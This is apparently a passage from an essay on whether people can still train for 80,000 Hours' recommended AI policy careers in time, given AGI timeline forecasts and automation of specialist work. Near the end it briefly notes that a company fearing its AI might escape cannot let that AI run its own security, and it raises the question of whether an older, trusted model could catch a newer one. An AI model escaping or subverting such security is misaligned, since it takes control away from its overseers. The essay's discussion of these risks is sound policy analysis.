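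The effect of philanthropic funding is especially hard to separate from that of the advice because Coefficient Giving provides much of the funding and also pays for much of the advice. If it pays a think tank to hire a chip expert, the field grows by one person even if the expert has never heard of 80,000 Hours. If the expert did apply because of 80,000 Hours, the hire still depended on the funding.

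Some evidence suggests that information matters as well as money. In 2018 an 80,000 Hours adviser surveyed 134 people in the community about what was stopping them from going into AI policy. 80,000 Hours reports that the main obstacle was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and funding. A good career review can provide that information, but not credentials or funding.

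Fellowships can help people enter these careers. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks, and RAND has run fellowships in technology and security policy. A fellowship gives a chip engineer who knows nobody in Washington a salary, a credential and initial contacts, which may help more than reading, although someone still has to suggest applying.

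The graduate student's plan depended on both the 2020 list and the fellowship they had in mind, which is run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Without the list, the student might never have thought of using their knowledge of hardware to influence AI policy. The fellowship is decades older than 80,000 Hours, and the student expected that a rejection would significantly change their view of whether they were suited to policy. If they got in and stayed in policy, it would be fair to say that this would not have happened without both 80,000 Hours and the fellowship.

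## Is there still time to train for these paths?

Most of the people who wrote about acting on the advice were just starting to train, and they planned as if they had years to do it. Someone who starts now may not have that long, because the important decisions about AI may come before she finishes, or AI may become able to do the job she is training for.

### How long the training takes

| Path | Starting point | Likely training |
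|---|---|---|
| AI security | Experienced security professional | None needed before applying |
| AI security | Software or IT worker | A few years in a job that teaches security |
| China | No Chinese | 6–18 months full-time for conversation, several years for formal writing |
| China | Little knowledge of the country | At least three years of study or residence |
| AI hardware | Engineer already working on AI chips | Little or none, though a policy fellowship may help |
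| AI hardware | No background | A degree, possibly a master's, then work in industry |

The China figures come from the 2018 guide. In it, 80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese takes English speakers about four times as long to learn as most European languages. Todd learned it two to three times faster than usual by living in China, speaking only Chinese as much as possible and practising one-to-one. Few people can do this. If full-time study means 40 hours a week, someone who studies for ten would need two to six years to hold a conversation, and still could not read a ministry's draft rules.

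Information security is the easiest of the three paths to enter from another career. Bloomfield observed that many people in the field had moved from other IT jobs, and that a certificate could help someone without a degree get a first job. But he advised spending the first few years at an employer with good security, because small organisations often have nobody to teach a beginner. Learning the AI part of the job takes much less time. 80,000 Hours lists a week-long bootcamp among the ways to prepare.

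Hardware has no comparable short cut. According to 80,000 Hours' review of that path, people can pick up some knowledge of chips while doing other policy research, but the expertise most needed takes "some years of studying or working with hardware". Industry jobs usually require a degree in computer engineering.

### How long there might be

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a forecast with unusually short timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. At that point, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress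 about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, so a year's work at Anthropic might produce between 16 months and three years of progress at the old rate.

The group's forecasts have also moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group had changed its dates only slightly and felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, the group changed them again. New evidence is a good reason to change a forecast, but students can't replan a four-year degree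 each time one changes.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also shortened his AGI timeline. In December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away, but he now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

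Other forecasters expect AGI to take decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median date of 2050. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI would have to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its estimate.

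Ramez Naam thinks the short-timeline forecasts rely too heavily on tests with clear right answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, which show it completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

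People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give 2050 less weight but not to ignore it, because 18 months of fast progress can't show whether the next step will be harder.

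### A student starting now

A student who starts a four-year computer engineering degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in mid-2030. After two years at a chip company, she would reach her first policy job in mid-2032.

| Forecast | What happens | Where she is |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI automates AI research in 2027 | In her first or second year |
| Hassabis | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Still studying |
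| Todd's middle scenario | AI automates AI research in the early 2030s | Finishing her degree or working in industry |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI in 2050 | About 18 years into her policy career |

Todd's middle scenario comes from a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026. In his fastest scenario, AI takes over AI research within a couple of years. In the middle one, a shortage of computing power and other obstacles delay this until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop yielding improvements and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

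Todd argues that students may do more good by planning for a slightly later date than the fastest scenario, even though they risk being too late. Students can do little by 2029, and he thinks someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Others argue that everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would count for most.

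Whether a student should finish her training depends on when she expects the crucial decisions to come. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they will come in either 2028 or 2033. If she leaves university now for a junior job, she can contribute 1 unit of good in 2028, or 3 in 2033 after learning at work. If she finishes her training, she can contribute nothing in 2028 but 6 units in 2033. Suppose also that help in 2028 counts three times as much because so few people will be ready. The junior job is then worth 3 units in either case, while training is worth nothing if the decisions come in 2028 and 6 units if they come in 2033. She should stay at university if she thinks 2033 is more likely than 2028.

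If help in 2028 counts six times as much, she should stay only if she puts the chance of 2028 below one in three. But if training would let her contribute 30 units in 2033, she should stay unless she is at least 90 percent sure of 2028. A tenfold advantage over someone with several years' experience seems optimistic for a new policy researcher, since Todd was describing ten years of promotion in government.

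A student can keep training and still have some chance of helping early. She could write about chip policy during her degree, advise a researcher on a technical question, or apply for a fellowship before she graduates.

An experienced chip engineer should probably start looking for policy work now. More training would add little to what she can do, and if she waits, she might lose the chance to help at all.

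In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback if AI takes longer. Few beginners could train for any of the three paths in that time. They can more easily have a fallback, because engineering and security skills are useful in other jobs.

### How the advice has changed

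On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would concentrate on advanced AI. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have guessed five years earlier. It wanted people to act while laws and norms were still unsettled. It encouraged readers to ask whether their plans fitted their best guess about when AGI would arrive, and to consider work that would have an impact sooner.

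80,000 Hours called this a bet that might fail. If AI progress stalls, some people will have left useful training for jobs that turned out not to be urgent, and they may trust the organization's next warning less. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that the bet would draw attention away from other problems, and it still didn't think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

A fully rewritten edition of Todd's book, *80,000 Hours*, came out on 26 May 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. In the interview about it, Todd advises established people to focus on the fastest scenario and most younger people to plan for a somewhat later one. Qureshi, who interviewed him, summarises his method for moving into AI risk work within months as a short course on the main problems, conversations with people in the field, applications for jobs and fellowships, and a piece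 of work to show employers. Todd warns that many of the jobs are very competitive, and suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill in any field that will teach it.

Someone with an existing skill can add knowledge of AI in a few months, but learning to secure a network or read Chinese policy documents takes longer. The faster AI progresses, the more the advice favours people who have already trained in these fields for other reasons.

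80,000 Hours already favoured existing experts in its 2023 hardware review. The researchers who doubted that demand for chip experts would stay strong were looking five years ahead, to mid-2028. The student in the example graduates two years after that. 80,000 Hours guessed that useful work would remain for years but might shift from inventing rules to working out the details of particular policies. The location checks and export rules of 2026 suggest that this shift has begun.

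80,000 Hours has adapted its China advice less. It still recommends that people who want to do safety research at a Chinese AI company first study at a top graduate school, publish in leading journals and work at a major company. That is sensible preparation for a long career, but someone who started today might still be studying in 2030, when 80,000 Hours thinks AGI could plausibly exist. 80,000 Hours should at least tell readers which forecast this advice is based on.

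### Will AI do the specialists' work?

Todd expects AI's effect on a job to be easy to miss at first. Suppose AI can do 0.5 percent of an analyst's work this year and the share grows eightfold each year. It can do 4 percent next year, 32 percent the year after, and essentially all of it in the fourth year, when a student who starts now is finishing her degree. If the share only doubles each year, AI can do 4 percent in the fourth year and can't do all the work until the ninth. Todd cites benchmarks that improve at rates across this range, but Naam's data suggest that performance on real work may rise more slowly.

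Until AI can do nearly all of a job, it may increase demand for the people who do the rest. Todd gives the example of radiologists, who spend about a third of their time analysing images. If AI doubles the speed of the analysis, a radiologist can do 20 percent more work. Even if AI makes the analysis instant, she can do only 50 percent more, because she still has to talk to patients and colleagues. Employment of radiologists has risen despite years of predictions that AI would replace them.

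Cash machines had a similar effect on bank tellers. They roughly halved the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and total teller employment rose for another 20 years. It fell after customers began banking on their phones and stopped needing branches. A specialist might likewise benefit from AI for years and then lose her job when nobody needs the work.

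In security, AI models such as Mythos already do some of the highly skilled work of finding flaws. But finding flaws faster creates more work for the people who decide which to repair first, and attackers can use similar models. Even with Mythos, Anthropic had to borrow engineers from its product teams in 2026, which suggests that better AI can increase the need for human defenders, at least for a time.

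Another reason to keep people in security is that a company worried about its AI escaping can't safely let that AI run its security. The company could use an older model it trusts more, but someone would still have to judge whether that model could catch the newer one.

Translation looks more exposed to automation. 80,000 Hours says translation apps are improving rapidly but still expects spoken Chinese to be worth learning, partly because it helps people make friends and shows an interest in the country. It gives no measurements of how well the apps handle policy documents. Its argument also applies more to conversation than to formal written Chinese, which takes far longer to learn and is easier to translate by machine. Automation aside, 80,000 Hours warns that full-time translation jobs specialising in AI safety may be hard to find.

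Suppose a China analyst spends half her time reading and translating, and AI makes that half ten times faster. She could cover about 80 percent more material. A think tank might then ask her to follow more ministries or employ fewer analysts. It would still want someone who could notice differences between the Chinese and American accounts of a promise on military AI, and who knew an official to ask about them.

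AI may automate some of chip experts' work sooner than the rest. An AI that could replace AI researchers could presumably also estimate chip production or draft a policy brief. It might help design a secure chip too, but governments would still want people they trusted to test the design, especially if the AI came from a company the chip was meant to monitor. Inspectors also have to visit data centres and check for tampering, and Todd expects complex physical work to take longer to automate.

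Automation could make chips more important. In Todd's account, a company that automated AI research might run the equivalent of 10 million researchers, but its supply of chips would limit how much they could do. A government that knew who had the chips would then know who could make the fastest progress. The hardware review makes a similar point, which it describes as speculative, but doesn't discuss whether AI would do the hardware experts' work.

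AI may reduce the number of routine jobs on all three paths while making trusted experts more valuable. The US government forced Anthropic to disable a public version of Mythos within days of its release, according to 80,000 Hours, and people still dispute how dangerous the model was. An AI can contribute an analysis to such a dispute, but officials have to decide whose analysis to believe and take responsibility for the decision.

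This helps people who already have a reputation more than those who are training. Todd expects many organisations to employ more managers overseeing AI agents and perhaps fewer junior staff. In junior jobs, security engineers learn what good security looks like, and China analysts meet the officials who may later trust them. If AI takes over most of that work, employers could be short of experienced specialists and still have little reason to hire beginners.
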